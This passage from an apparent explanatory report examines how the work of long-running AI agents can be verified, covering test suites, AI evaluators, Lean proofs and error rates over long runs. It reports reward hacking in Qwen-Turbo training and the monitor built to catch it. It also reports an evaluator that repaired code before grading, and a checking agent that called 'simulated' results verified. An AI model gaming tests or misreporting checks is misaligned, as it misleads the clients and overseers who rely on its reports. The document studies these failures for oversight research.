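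Together, the two studies show a wide gap between passing tests and passing review on short tasks, but very little about how that gap changes with length. In the 2026 study, the original human changes averaged about 17 lines, and about half of the AI changes that passed the tests were acceptable. In the 2025 study, the human changes averaged over 500 lines, and none of the passing AI changes were acceptable. This difference may not be due to length, because METR told the 2026 maintainers to ignore missing tests, and missing tests alone would have ruled out all four passing attempts in 2025. The models and reviewers also differed.

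### When the tests don't match the request

One of METR's 2025 issues required a function that runs a given operation on every item in a list. The agent's function returned the list, and the human developer's returned nothing. Neither the issue's specification nor its tests covered what the function should return, so both versions passed.

Tests can also be stricter than the request. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, examined SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark meant to contain longer and more realistic tasks than SWE-bench Verified. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A researcher, using investigations by AI agents, judged 200 of them broken, while experienced software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about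 30% of the benchmark is broken and no longer recommends it.

The audit found four main faults:

- Some tests require details of the implementation that the task never mentioned, so they reject working solutions.
- Some task descriptions leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- Some tests cover too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work can pass.
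- Some descriptions point towards the wrong behavior or contradict the tests.

Weak coverage was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The true share of broken tasks could be higher than 30%, because the engineers reviewed only the tasks that the filter flagged. If the 30% estimate is right, a model that passes 80.3% of the benchmark must pass at least a third of the broken tasks.

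OpenAI traces many of these faults to where the tests came from. A developer who adds tests to a change writes them to confirm that particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, rather than to set a standard that any correct solution would meet. Bun's tests had a similar origin, but their narrowness did much less harm because the port was meant to reproduce the behavior the tests had been written for.

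### Cheap, faithful and hard to fool

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by Alibaba's Qwen Team, which develops AI models, argues that every check is only a stand-in for what the user wants. It judges checks by three properties. *Scalability* is whether a check is practical to use at the scale of AI training. *Faithfulness* is how much of the user's real intent it reflects. *Robustness* is whether its verdicts stay reliable on varied and adversarial work, including work from a model trained to get good verdicts.

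According to the paper, a check should be scalable, faithful to what the user wants, and robust, but each of the usual checks lacks one of these qualities. Tests scale well and are fairly robust, but they cover only a small part of what the user wants. AI judges scale well and can consider much more of it, but a model that keeps improving can learn to exploit them. Experts are faithful and robust, but there aren't enough of them. This is a useful rough guide, though expert verdicts aren't especially stable. The maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the human changes that their own projects had accepted.

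The paper's own results also suggest that tests are less robust than it implies. The researchers trained the model Qwen-Turbo on software issues, rewarding it when its changes passed the tests. Averaged across three versions of SWE-bench, 28.57% of its attempts passed the tests in ways the researchers classed as hacking, and another 40.22% passed without hacking.

The researchers then added a monitor that read each run's commands, file accesses and edits, and reduced the reward when it detected a forbidden shortcut. During training, an AI reviewer checked samples of recent runs, and the researchers added any new tricks it found to the monitor's list. The share of hacked passes fell to 0.56%, while clean passes rose to 60.53%.

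The finished code wasn't enough to show whether the monitor helped. The model's total pass rate, counting both legitimate solutions and shortcuts, was 68.79% without the monitor and 61.09% with it. Anyone who looked only at the test results would have concluded that monitoring made the model worse, although the monitored model solved one and a half times as many issues legitimately. A pass rate inflated by shortcuts doesn't predict how an agent will do on work where no shortcut exists, even though a client might not mind how the agent arrived at correct code.

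The 0.56% figure is probably too low, because the researchers used the same monitor to train the model and to count the hacks. Any hack the monitor missed would count as a clean pass.

Using the finished product instead of just reading it can also improve a check. For websites, the researchers first used AI judges that looked at code and screenshots, but models trained against these judges wrote longer and longer code to raise their scores. The researchers then had a program click, scroll and type on each site in a browser, and gave a judge the recording. Models trained this way did better on held-out tasks, and their code length stayed stable.

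Users can judge the work most faithfully, but they rarely spell out what they want in advance. In a study of 125,528 records of software engineers working with a coding assistant, an AI model labeled each of the engineers' replies. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of replies expressed disapproval, 3.5% expressed approval, and the rest were neutral. About a fifth of the complaints concerned misunderstood requests. Engineers in a long conversation can correct a misunderstanding as soon as they see it, but if an agent works alone for three days, the same misunderstanding can affect everything it builds.

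### Judging a whole repository

The researchers tried an AI evaluator on whole projects, using 104 tasks from a benchmark called NL2Repo. In each task, an agent receives a written description and has to produce a complete code repository (all the files of a software project). The researchers kept up to four repositories per task, written by different models. The evaluator turned the description into a checklist, checked each repository against it and gave an overall score.

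The researchers graded the evaluator by running the original project's tests on each repository. *Best-of-N accuracy* is the percentage of tasks on which the evaluator gave its highest score to the repository that did best on those tests. With four candidates and no ties, random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers also measured the average loss, which is the average gap between the best available test score and the chosen repository's score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

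They revised the evaluator's instructions several times, mostly to correct faults in how it worked:

| Version | Fault that the revision addressed | Best-of-N accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | Judged code by reading it, with few or no tests | 57.9% | 0.086 |
| v2 | Tested single functions but not the whole project | 63.9% | 0.088 |
| v3 | Repaired the code it was grading, ran the project's own tests or excused failures | 62.4% | 0.081 |
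| v4 | Read far more of the code than it needed to | 67.4% | 0.089 |
| v5 | None; added long lists of banned commands and extra procedures | 59.6% | 0.098 |

The evaluator's faults resemble those of human reviewers. The v3 problems are the most serious, because an evaluator that fixes a bug before grading hides the bug from the client. The fall at v5 suggests that a longer rulebook can make a reviewer worse. The researchers think the model couldn't follow all the extra rules coherently.

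Accuracy overstates the improvement from v1 to v4. The evaluator picked the best repository more often, but its average loss hardly changed, so its remaining mistakes must have been worse. The results are also noisy. The evaluator in these trials was apparently Qwen 3.6 Plus, whose accuracy was only 62.6% in a separate comparison using the v4 instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 did best in that comparison, with an accuracy of 70.4% and an average loss of 0.052.

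Choosing the best of four repositories is also easier than deciding whether any of them is good enough. The instructions set the passing mark at 8, and the repositories that Opus 4.7 passed averaged only 0.615 on the hidden tests. A client who relied on its verdict would often receive a project with many failing functions.

The evaluator was still useful for choosing training data. Training a small model on 9,139 examples that the evaluator had approved raised its benchmark score from 11.41 to 23.52, compared with 21.61 for the same number of randomly chosen examples. Using all 19,050 examples without filtering gave 24.75, so filtering helped, but less than having about twice as much data.

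These accuracy figures all depend on the hidden tests being right. The paper argues that tests written in advance can't cover a project whose design is left to the agent, but it then uses such tests as its approximate truth. If the evaluator marked a repository down for a real fault that the tests missed, the study could count that as a mistake. The evaluator could therefore be better or worse than the figures indicate, and the SWE-bench Pro audit gives good reason to take this problem seriously.

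### Has checking become harder than producing?

*The Verification Horizon* opens with the claim that producing complex solutions is no longer difficult for coding agents and that reliably checking them has become the harder problem. The experiments don't test this directly, since the researchers never compare the hours, money or skill needed to check a project with those needed to produce it.

The tests in the monitoring experiment were incomplete because they examined the final code, while the evidence of hacking was in the record of the run. Once the researchers also checked that record, an automated process removed nearly all of the hacking it could recognize. The first check in the website experiment was also incomplete, because the judges never used the sites, and a better check was available. Neither result shows that checking is harder than doing the work.

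The results of training without the monitor do support a narrower claim in the paper, that no fixed check stays reliable as a model improves. Late in that training, the pass rate on the tests stayed high but the share of clean passes fell sharply, so tests that had worked at the start no longer measured what the researchers cared about. The claim applies most strongly to training, where a model has thousands of chances to learn a check's weaknesses.

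The repository experiment comes closest to supporting the main claim. A strong model with carefully revised instructions still chose the wrong repository on about 30% of tasks and passed many faulty repositories. But producing a correct repository was also difficult. If it had been easy, the repositories that passed would have done much better on the hidden tests.

The Qwen Team's claim is plausible only if "producing" means writing something that looks like a solution. It isn't fair to compare that with confirming that a solution is right. By the same standard, a sudoku solution would be harder to check than to produce, because filling 81 squares with random digits is faster than checking the 27 rows, columns and boxes.

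But it is the comparison a client faces. At their fastest, the agents porting Bun wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, faster than any human could review them.

How much this matters for longer projects depends on where the checks come from. Running an existing test suite takes little human time, even when it contains a million checks. The Qwen researchers estimate that covering every feature and unusual case in a new project would easily take hundreds of tests, and somebody has to decide what each one should require. The Bun team had been building its tests since 2021, while a company that asks agents for a new product of the same size would start with none.

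## Can weeks of research or mathematics be checked by the result?

A mathematical proof is supposed to contain all the evidence for its conclusion, so a reader can check it without knowing how long it took to find. But the conclusion of an experimental paper also depends on choices of data, methods and comparisons, and the paper may contain little evidence of the alternatives that the author never tried.

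### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a *proof assistant*, a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. For example, to state and prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author first defines a number n as even if n = k + k for some k. The author then starts with two even numbers, a = r + r and b = s + s, chooses r + s as the k for their sum, and uses the rules of addition to show that a + b = (r + s) + (r + s).

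A small program called the *kernel* checks each of these inferences against a fixed set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. Authors rarely write out every step, and use automated tools to fill in the gaps. Those tools may have bugs, but the kernel checks whatever they produce, so a reader only has to trust the kernel. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, puts proof assistants in the top tier of verifiers because their verdict doesn't depend on any AI model's opinion.

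The kernel's running time depends on the length of the formal proof and how much calculation its steps require, not on how long the proof took to find. The exponent a in V = c × H^a therefore stays close to zero unless longer tasks produce longer proofs. Even then, the extra checking takes up a computer's time rather than a reviewer's.

Writing the formal proof can take substantial work. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI's system took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17, about a fifth as long, to formalize and verify it. Elapsed hours don't measure how much computing each stage used.

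### What the kernel can't check

People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Suppose someone wants a theorem about natural numbers smaller than 5 and writes the condition as n − 5 < 0. No natural number meets that condition, so the kernel will accept a proof of any claim about the numbers that meet it, even that they are all greater than 100. The proof is valid, but it shows nothing about the numbers smaller than 5.

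A proof can also use an added axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post about some earlier OpenAI proofs, warns about both problems. Added axioms are easy to find because Lean can list every axiom a theorem uses. Finding a mismatched statement takes someone who understands both Lean and the mathematics.

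Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems divides the work in the same way. Software verifies solutions automatically, but new problems that people propose go through careful review before they join the benchmark. The organizers want problems that need few definitions beyond those in Mathlib, Lean's main library, with perhaps a page of extra setup. Research can need far more, and a mistake in any new definition can change what the theorem means. People therefore have more to check as the statement and its definitions get longer, regardless of the proof's length.

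Besides correct logic, mathematicians expect a paper to cite the earlier arguments it uses, and running Lean's kernel can't check for that. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of ten results with Lean proofs in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026). Vidmar reports in *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* (2026) that two mathematicians recognized their own uncited arguments in those results. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026), OpenAI answered accusations of misconduct by saying that it was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians.

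### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, with average computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Although the runs were short, the tasks may not have been, since some of the problems had been open for years.

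*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that about 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs, which leaves roughly 216 of the 372 groups without one. The release therefore allows a comparison between mathematics with and without formal proofs, but the comparison is imperfect because some fields are much easier to formalize than others.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's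 *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Either way, a careful reader, human or AI, had to find a mistake that the kernel would have rejected automatically in a formal proof.

The more often the model failed, the more reason there is to doubt its results without Lean proofs. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the roughly 3,600 unsuccessful attempts still produced manuscripts that looked right, and that OpenAI published those manuscripts. The release would then contain about 36 wrong results. Nearly all would be among the 216 without Lean proofs, making up about one in six of that group. Failed attempts don't cast the same doubt on a formal proof, because Lean's kernel checks its steps directly.

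Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model couldn't solve. Infobae reports that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that nobody has checked in Lean.

The Lean proofs weren't fully verified either. Leech and colleagues write that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. But comparing a statement and its definitions with a known problem is usually much less work than reading a research paper line by line.

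Outside mathematicians have so far offered mostly first impressions of the other manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in number theory, his field. Seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He expects the community to take time to accept the results. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the roughly 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming.

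Bad writing also makes a proof harder to verify when the only way to check it is to read it, even if the argument is correct. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the manuscripts he looked at were better at citing other authors. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favorite problems.

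OpenAI had acknowledged this difficulty months earlier. In February it ran a model on ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof, and *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. If a model can produce them in three hours, experts will not have time to review them all.

### When the result is a claim

An agent that studies how AI models behave delivers a paper that makes a claim, along with the code and data behind it, but usually can't deliver a proof.

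In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested whether agents could produce good papers of this kind. They took research questions from two unpublished papers written for the NeurIPS conference and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that analyzes tables is given data it isn't suited to. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for running experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers.

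The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults on rented processors, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete manuscripts. The researchers rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on detection 1 out of 6.

The main fault in the detection paper was that the agent drew too broad a conclusion from its evidence. It had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked well and concluded that no such signal would, which a handful of failed attempts can't establish. Rerunning the code wouldn't have exposed this problem, because the code did reproduce the results. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the final papers hid or misrepresented experiments, although the agents had to correct five false reports from their helpers along the way.

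The reviewers needed different kinds of knowledge to see the faults. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the detection paper, knew the earlier research well enough to see that the paper largely repeated one study and did only a fraction of the work of another. David Africa noticed that the personas agent appeared to have hand-picked its five main traits, and that one of its measures might be circular. Both had worked on the same question themselves, as part of projects that took months.

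Some of these faults were visible without that background, though. The agents used AI reviewers, whose final reports made many of the same criticisms, including that six hand-designed statistics couldn't support such a general negative claim. But the AI reviewers listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. The experts were better at recognizing which faults ruined the papers. Since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good one.

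Kirgis and colleagues say that grading this thorough means spending "days on the review", which is one reason they could study only two papers. A few days is a small share of the months the original research took, but it could be close to the six days the agent ran. That figure also leaves out the time the reviewers had already spent learning the subject. Conferences usually don't have reviewers who know a question this well. Although separate NeurIPS committees agreed on most decisions, Kirgis and colleagues report that a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

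Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. A repeat of the detection task with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same faults. The researchers couldn't test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research.

### Research with a score

Checking is easier when a program can measure the research's target. Kirgis and colleagues list several such projects, including the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher by Wen and colleagues (2026). Its agents worked in parallel to look for better ways to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Each method's score was the performance of the strong model it trained, so nobody had to judge an argument to rank the methods.

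A score can still mislead if agents try many methods and report the best. Suppose 100 methods are equally good, but each measured score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring one will look, on average, 2.5 points better than it is. With 1,000 methods, the exaggeration is about 3.2 points. Longer runs can try more methods, so their best scores can be more exaggerated, but testing the winner once on fresh data corrects for this, however long the search took.

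Test data can become less reliable when it is reused to choose among changes. AIDE2 improves the tools and instructions of an automated experimenter, testing each change on separate benchmarks and keeping those that score better. This guards against improvements that only work on one set of tasks. But once the system has used the separate benchmarks to choose among many changes, their scores can become inflated too, and an unbiased estimate requires another set.

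Fresh data can't show whether the target was the right one. A method for training strong models might work only with the models in the experiment. It might also depend on the weak model making different mistakes from a human supervisor. To find out, researchers would have to change the experiment, and deciding which changes matter takes the kind of judgment the score was meant to replace.

### Judging how hard an agent tried

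*Obstacles to the scalable oversight of auto-alignment research*, a 2026 post, is about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, and focuses on research decisions that have no reliable score. The post argues that people will find it harder to notice failures in this work as models improve. According to the post, even the best human checkers won't be able to tell whether a model did as well as it could, thorough checking will become too expensive, and models could tailor their answers to their judges.

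Effort is especially hard to check in long projects. If an agent reports that it found nothing, either there was nothing to find or it didn't search properly. To tell which, a reviewer might have to do a thorough search themselves. The detection agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours and finished with 59% of its model budget unspent, which strongly suggests that its search was shallow. If it had spent the rest of its budget on pointless experiments, the search would have been just as shallow but would have looked more thorough in the record.

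The post draws on automated research runs at an organization called Arcadia and on Geoguessr, a game in which players work out where a photograph was taken. Players have to weigh vague clues, as researchers often do, but each photograph has a known location, so we can tell when a judge is wrong. The post compares this with mathematics and coding. It reports that debate, in which AI models argue before a judge, shows promise on typical benchmarks but fails on tasks that involve judgment calls like those in alignment research. Geoguessr is a sensible substitute for such tasks, though it is easier to score than a research plan, which may have several good alternatives.

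*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives more reasons to expect reviewers to miss errors. Training agents to satisfy reviewers removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make different kinds of mistakes than people do, or use arguments that people can't evaluate. Because agents share training data and often weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior), their errors may be correlated. If ten agents all miss the same kind of error, their agreement is not much better evidence than the opinion of one.

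Others are more hopeful. In his talk on supervising AI, Leike said that academic research, including alignment research, is also easier to evaluate than to do. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, takes a more qualified view in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He thinks experimental research is harder to evaluate than work where the goal is to improve a number, and conceptual research may be harder still, because people check it mainly by thinking about it. He hopes that automated experimental work can test and improve the methods for evaluating everything else.

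Carlsmith's plan depends on people being able to check the experimental work first. The two rejected papers are somewhat encouraging, since both were experimental and the reviewers were confident in their verdicts. But the papers' faults were fairly obvious, and a stronger agent's faults might be harder to spot.

### Replication and spot checks

If reviewers can't judge a piece of research by reading it, they can repeat it. The easiest way is to run the original code again, but this also repeats any mistake in the code or the data. An independent replication uses new code or new data. It can take as long as the original if most of the work was measurement, as in a medical trial that follows patients for five years. It takes much less time if most of the work was searching. If a researcher spends a month trying 100 chemical recipes and finds one that works, the replicator only has to test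 that one.

Replication doesn't correct a bad design. The personas agent replicated its negative finding on several language models, some of which took about seven hours of processor time per run, but its choice of traits was still questionable.

Reviewers often lack what they need even to rerun the work. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the execution records or random seeds needed to reproduce a run. A seed is the number that determines a program's seemingly random choices. Without it, a rerun may give a different result even if the original was reported honestly.

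A spot check can be enough when a result is built from many similar pieces and can tolerate a few errors. Suppose an agent labels 10,000 documents and the client can accept a small share of wrong labels, but not 5%. If 5% are wrong, a random sample of 59 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^59) of containing at least one wrong label. A sample of 59 would work just as well for a million documents, so the exponent a is zero for this check. The client has to choose the sample after the agent has finished, or the agent could take more care over the documents it expects the client to read.

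Sampling works badly when a single error can invalidate the whole result. If one step in a 1,000-step proof is wrong, checking 59 random steps will find it only about 6% of the time. The sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts was a mistake of this kind.

Reviewers can improve their chances of finding errors by checking results that seem odd. When the detection agent ran its analysis on a second model, the result appeared to reverse its main finding. The agent checked the statistics and found an error. If the same error had produced the result the agent expected, it would have had much less reason to check.

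## How do mistakes and hidden side effects build up over a long run?

How much a reviewer should trust work that looks right depends partly on how often the agent fails at that kind of work. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to predict this from a task's length. He suggested that an agent has a constant *hazard rate*, meaning that it runs the same risk of failing for every minute a person would need for the task, however far it has already got. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, and the agent's 50% time horizon corresponds to their half-life.

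### A half-life for agents

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 40 hours, so it completes half of all 40-hour tasks. On Ord's model, an 80-hour task is like two 40-hour tasks in a row, and the agent completes half of a half, or 25%. The 160-hour migration is like four in a row, so its chance of success is 6.25%. In general:

p(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the task's length and h is the agent's horizon. Ord expects this pattern because a task consists of many steps, any of which can end the attempt, and a longer task has more of them. The formula also implies that agents are very reliable only on short tasks. The agent with the 40-hour horizon would reach 99% success only on tasks of about 35 minutes.

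### What a verdict is worth on a long task

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of good work and 10% of bad work, whatever the task's length. Suppose also that an agent makes 1,600 attempts at 40-hour tasks and half of them are good. The verifier accepts 720 of the 800 good attempts and 80 of the 800 bad ones, so 90% of the accepted work is good.

If the agent instead makes 1,600 attempts at 160-hour tasks, only 100 are good. The verifier accepts 90 of these and 150 of the 1,500 bad ones, so only 37.5% of the accepted work is good. The verifier is as accurate as before, but there is much more bad work for it to accept. For 90% of the accepted work to be good again, it could accept only 10 of the 1,500 bad attempts, an error rate of 0.67% instead of 10%.

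The acceptance rates in this illustrative calculation are invented, and Ord's formula treats success in each part of a task as independent of success in the others.

A better agent succeeds more often at any fixed length. One with a 160-hour horizon would complete half of all tasks as long as the migration, and 90% of the work accepted by the same verifier would again be good. How far clients can trust the verdicts therefore depends on the task's length relative to the agent's horizon. They can assign longer tasks without trusting the verdicts any less, as long as the horizon grows at least as fast as the tasks.

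However, this assumes that the better agent's mistakes are as easy to catch as the weaker agent's. Zhou and colleagues found that, in mathematics, verifiers caught a smaller share of stronger models' errors. If the verifier accepted 30% of the better agent's bad work instead of 10%, only 75% of the accepted work would be good.

### Does the failure rate fall as a run goes on?

METR's researchers had fitted a different curve to the same data, one that has success falling more slowly on very long tasks. With the value of β worked out earlier, their curve predicts that an agent would succeed on about 12% of tasks ten times as long as its horizon, while Ord's formula predicts 0.1%.

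In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew his claim that the rate is constant. He had been persuaded by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible formula to METR's data:

p(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

With k = 1, this is Ord's original model. The failure rate falls as a task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With k below 1, agents' predicted success rates are higher than in Ord's original model on tasks longer than their horizon and lower on shorter ones.

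The difference matters a great deal to anyone relying on a verdict. The table uses the same verifier as before:

| Task length | Success if k = 1 | Accepted work that is good | Success if k = 0.6 | Accepted work that is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 84% | 98% | 74% | 96% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 75% | 35% | 83% |
| Four times the horizon | 6.25% | 37.5% | 20% | 70% |
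| Eight times the horizon | 0.4% | 3% | 9% | 47% |

At four times the horizon, accepted work is probably bad on Ord's first model and probably good on his revised one.

It is less clear that agents really become more reliable as they work. Ord had pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same curve. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. Agents fail 28% of one-hour tasks. Nearly all the successes at ten hours are on easy tasks, so extending the tasks to eleven hours loses only 7% of those successes. The hourly failure rate seems to drop by three quarters, although it is constant for each kind of task.

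Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this problem is general. If the fitted curve has a k of 0.6, the rate within each task could be falling, constant or rising. A larger set of tasks wouldn't show which, because all three would produce the same curve.

Zhao learns more by comparing repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice in a row as to complete a two-hour task of the same kind once. If the rate rises during a run, the second hour of the long task is riskier than a fresh first hour, so the agent is more likely to complete the one-hour task twice than the two-hour task once. If the rate falls, the opposite is true.

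Zhao found no model with a falling rate in METR's data, which contain tens of thousands of runs, many of them repeats. For the five most capable models in the older data, comparing runs from different batches suggested a rising rate. In the newer data, nine of the ten most capable models seemed to have a rising rate, but none did when Zhao excluded tasks whose human completion times were estimated rather than measured.

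These results depend on several assumptions that the data can't test, including that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. They could also mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs, without the agent becoming less reliable as it works. Researchers would have to give agents the same task at several lengths to tell these explanations apart.

Wang, Bai and colleagues came close to this by adding subtasks to existing tasks in four areas, such as web browsing and databases. They measured how success changed across more than 3,100 runs with GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4. In most areas, success held up fairly well at first and then fell sharply. If the chance of failing at each step were constant, the biggest fall would have come at the start. This is some evidence that the chance of failing rises during a run, although the models are old and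 the extra subtasks may have been harder than the originals.

The table still applies to a client who gives an agent a typical task of a certain length. If agents complete 20% of such tasks, the agent has a 20% chance of success, whatever the reason. But the reason matters to a client who makes a particular job longer or reruns the agent after a rejection.

Zhao reports that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. In an extreme case, an agent would always complete 20% of tasks and never complete the rest. After one attempt at each task, 69% of the accepted work would be good. But if the client reran every rejected task until the verifier accepted something, the verifier would eventually accept work on every task, and only 20% of that work would be good.

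### One harmful action in 10,000 steps

An agent can also finish its task but do damage along the way. Suppose each step independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. A run of 1,000 steps then has a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.9999^1,000) of including at least one harmful step, and a run of 20,000 steps has an 86% chance.

On average, the shorter run contains 0.1 harmful actions and the longer one contains 2. If the client accepts an average of at most 0.01 missed harmful actions per run, the verifier can miss 10% of them in the shorter run but only 0.5% in the longer one. A run twenty times as long therefore needs a verifier with one twentieth the miss rate.

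This illustration also uses invented numbers, and the strict requirement comes partly from setting the limit per run. Twenty runs of 1,000 steps contain two harmful actions on average, the same as one run of 20,000 steps. A client who allows 0.01 missed harms per 1,000 steps can use the same verifier for both. A per-run limit is right for a company that starts as many long runs as it used to start short ones, because its agents will take twenty times as many steps.

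The 86% depends on harmful actions being independent, but the average does not. If harmful actions came in groups of five, with one group per 50,000 steps, a 20,000-step run would still contain two harmful actions on average, but only about a third of runs would contain any.

### Mistakes come in clusters

Real mistakes do tend to come in groups. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs by agents based on models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Of these, 565 were on software issues and averaged 28 steps, 1,851 were on computer use (tasks carried out in a terminal) and averaged 33 steps, and 102 were on the analysis of biological data and averaged 10 steps. The longest run had 200 steps, so they were all much shorter than a run lasting several days.

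The researchers counted a step as wrong if the agent's decision was mistaken given what it knew at the time and led away from a solution. Two people independently looked for the first wrong step in each run, and a third settled disagreements. For the software and computer-use runs, the researchers also had labels for every later step.

After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software and 5.3% of the time in computer use. After a wrong step, the rates were 40.4% and 58.1%, about 14 and 11 times as high.

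Rahman and colleagues conclude that errors spread from one step to the next. Some of the increase could instead come from hard tasks, on which agents make many separate mistakes, just as a mixture of tasks can distort METR's curve. But some direct evidence supports their conclusion. An AI model read the failed runs and classed each mistake as new or as a consequence of earlier ones. It classed 58% of the mistakes in the first third of a run as new, but only 39% of those in the last third.

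When mistakes cluster, bad runs can be easier to spot, because the same number of mistakes falls into fewer runs and each bad run contains more of them. At the rates found in software, about 5% of steps are wrong on average. If those mistakes were independent, 79% of 30-step runs would contain at least one. If the risk depends on whether the previous step was wrong, as it does in the data, the figure falls to about 60%.

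Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing each wrong step, independently of the others. If a run has only one wrong step, she will usually miss it, but if it has five, she will notice at least one 83% of the time. Finding one also gives her a reason to read the steps around it more closely.

However, the five steps may not give her separate chances to catch the mistake. If the agent wrongly believes that a table has no deleted records, the next five queries may all be reasonable given that belief. A reviewer who doesn't question the belief could approve all of them.

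The end of a run is a poor guide to whether the run succeeded. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step was labelled correct (a figure caption in the paper gives 83.5%). About 91% of all the steps in the paper's training data were labelled correct, so a step chosen at random would usually have looked fine too, and the finding doesn't show that agents hide their failures. Still, a reviewer who reads only the last few steps will miss most of these failures.

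The mistake that decides a failed run often comes long before the run ends. Rahman and colleagues tested AI judges on a set of failed runs, and the judges rarely found the exact step where the mistake happened. Among the computer-use runs in that set, the median first mistake was at step 7, and the median run had 24 steps. But in 43% of all failed runs, the researchers couldn't identify a single mistake that decided the outcome.

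Wang, Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original fault typically appeared 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. In one run, an agent responsible for checking noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents sometimes changed their plans after noticing a problem, but they never fully removed the false belief or faulty data that caused it.

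An AI model annotated these runs. In 59% of the 88 runs where people had already marked a decisive mistake, it placed the original fault within one step of that mistake. The researchers haven't checked its other labels against human ones, so the percentages could change. If they are roughly right, a reviewer can often find out why a run failed from the trajectory alone, without new experiments. But a longer trajectory gives the reviewer more to search through.

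### When more steps mean more repairs

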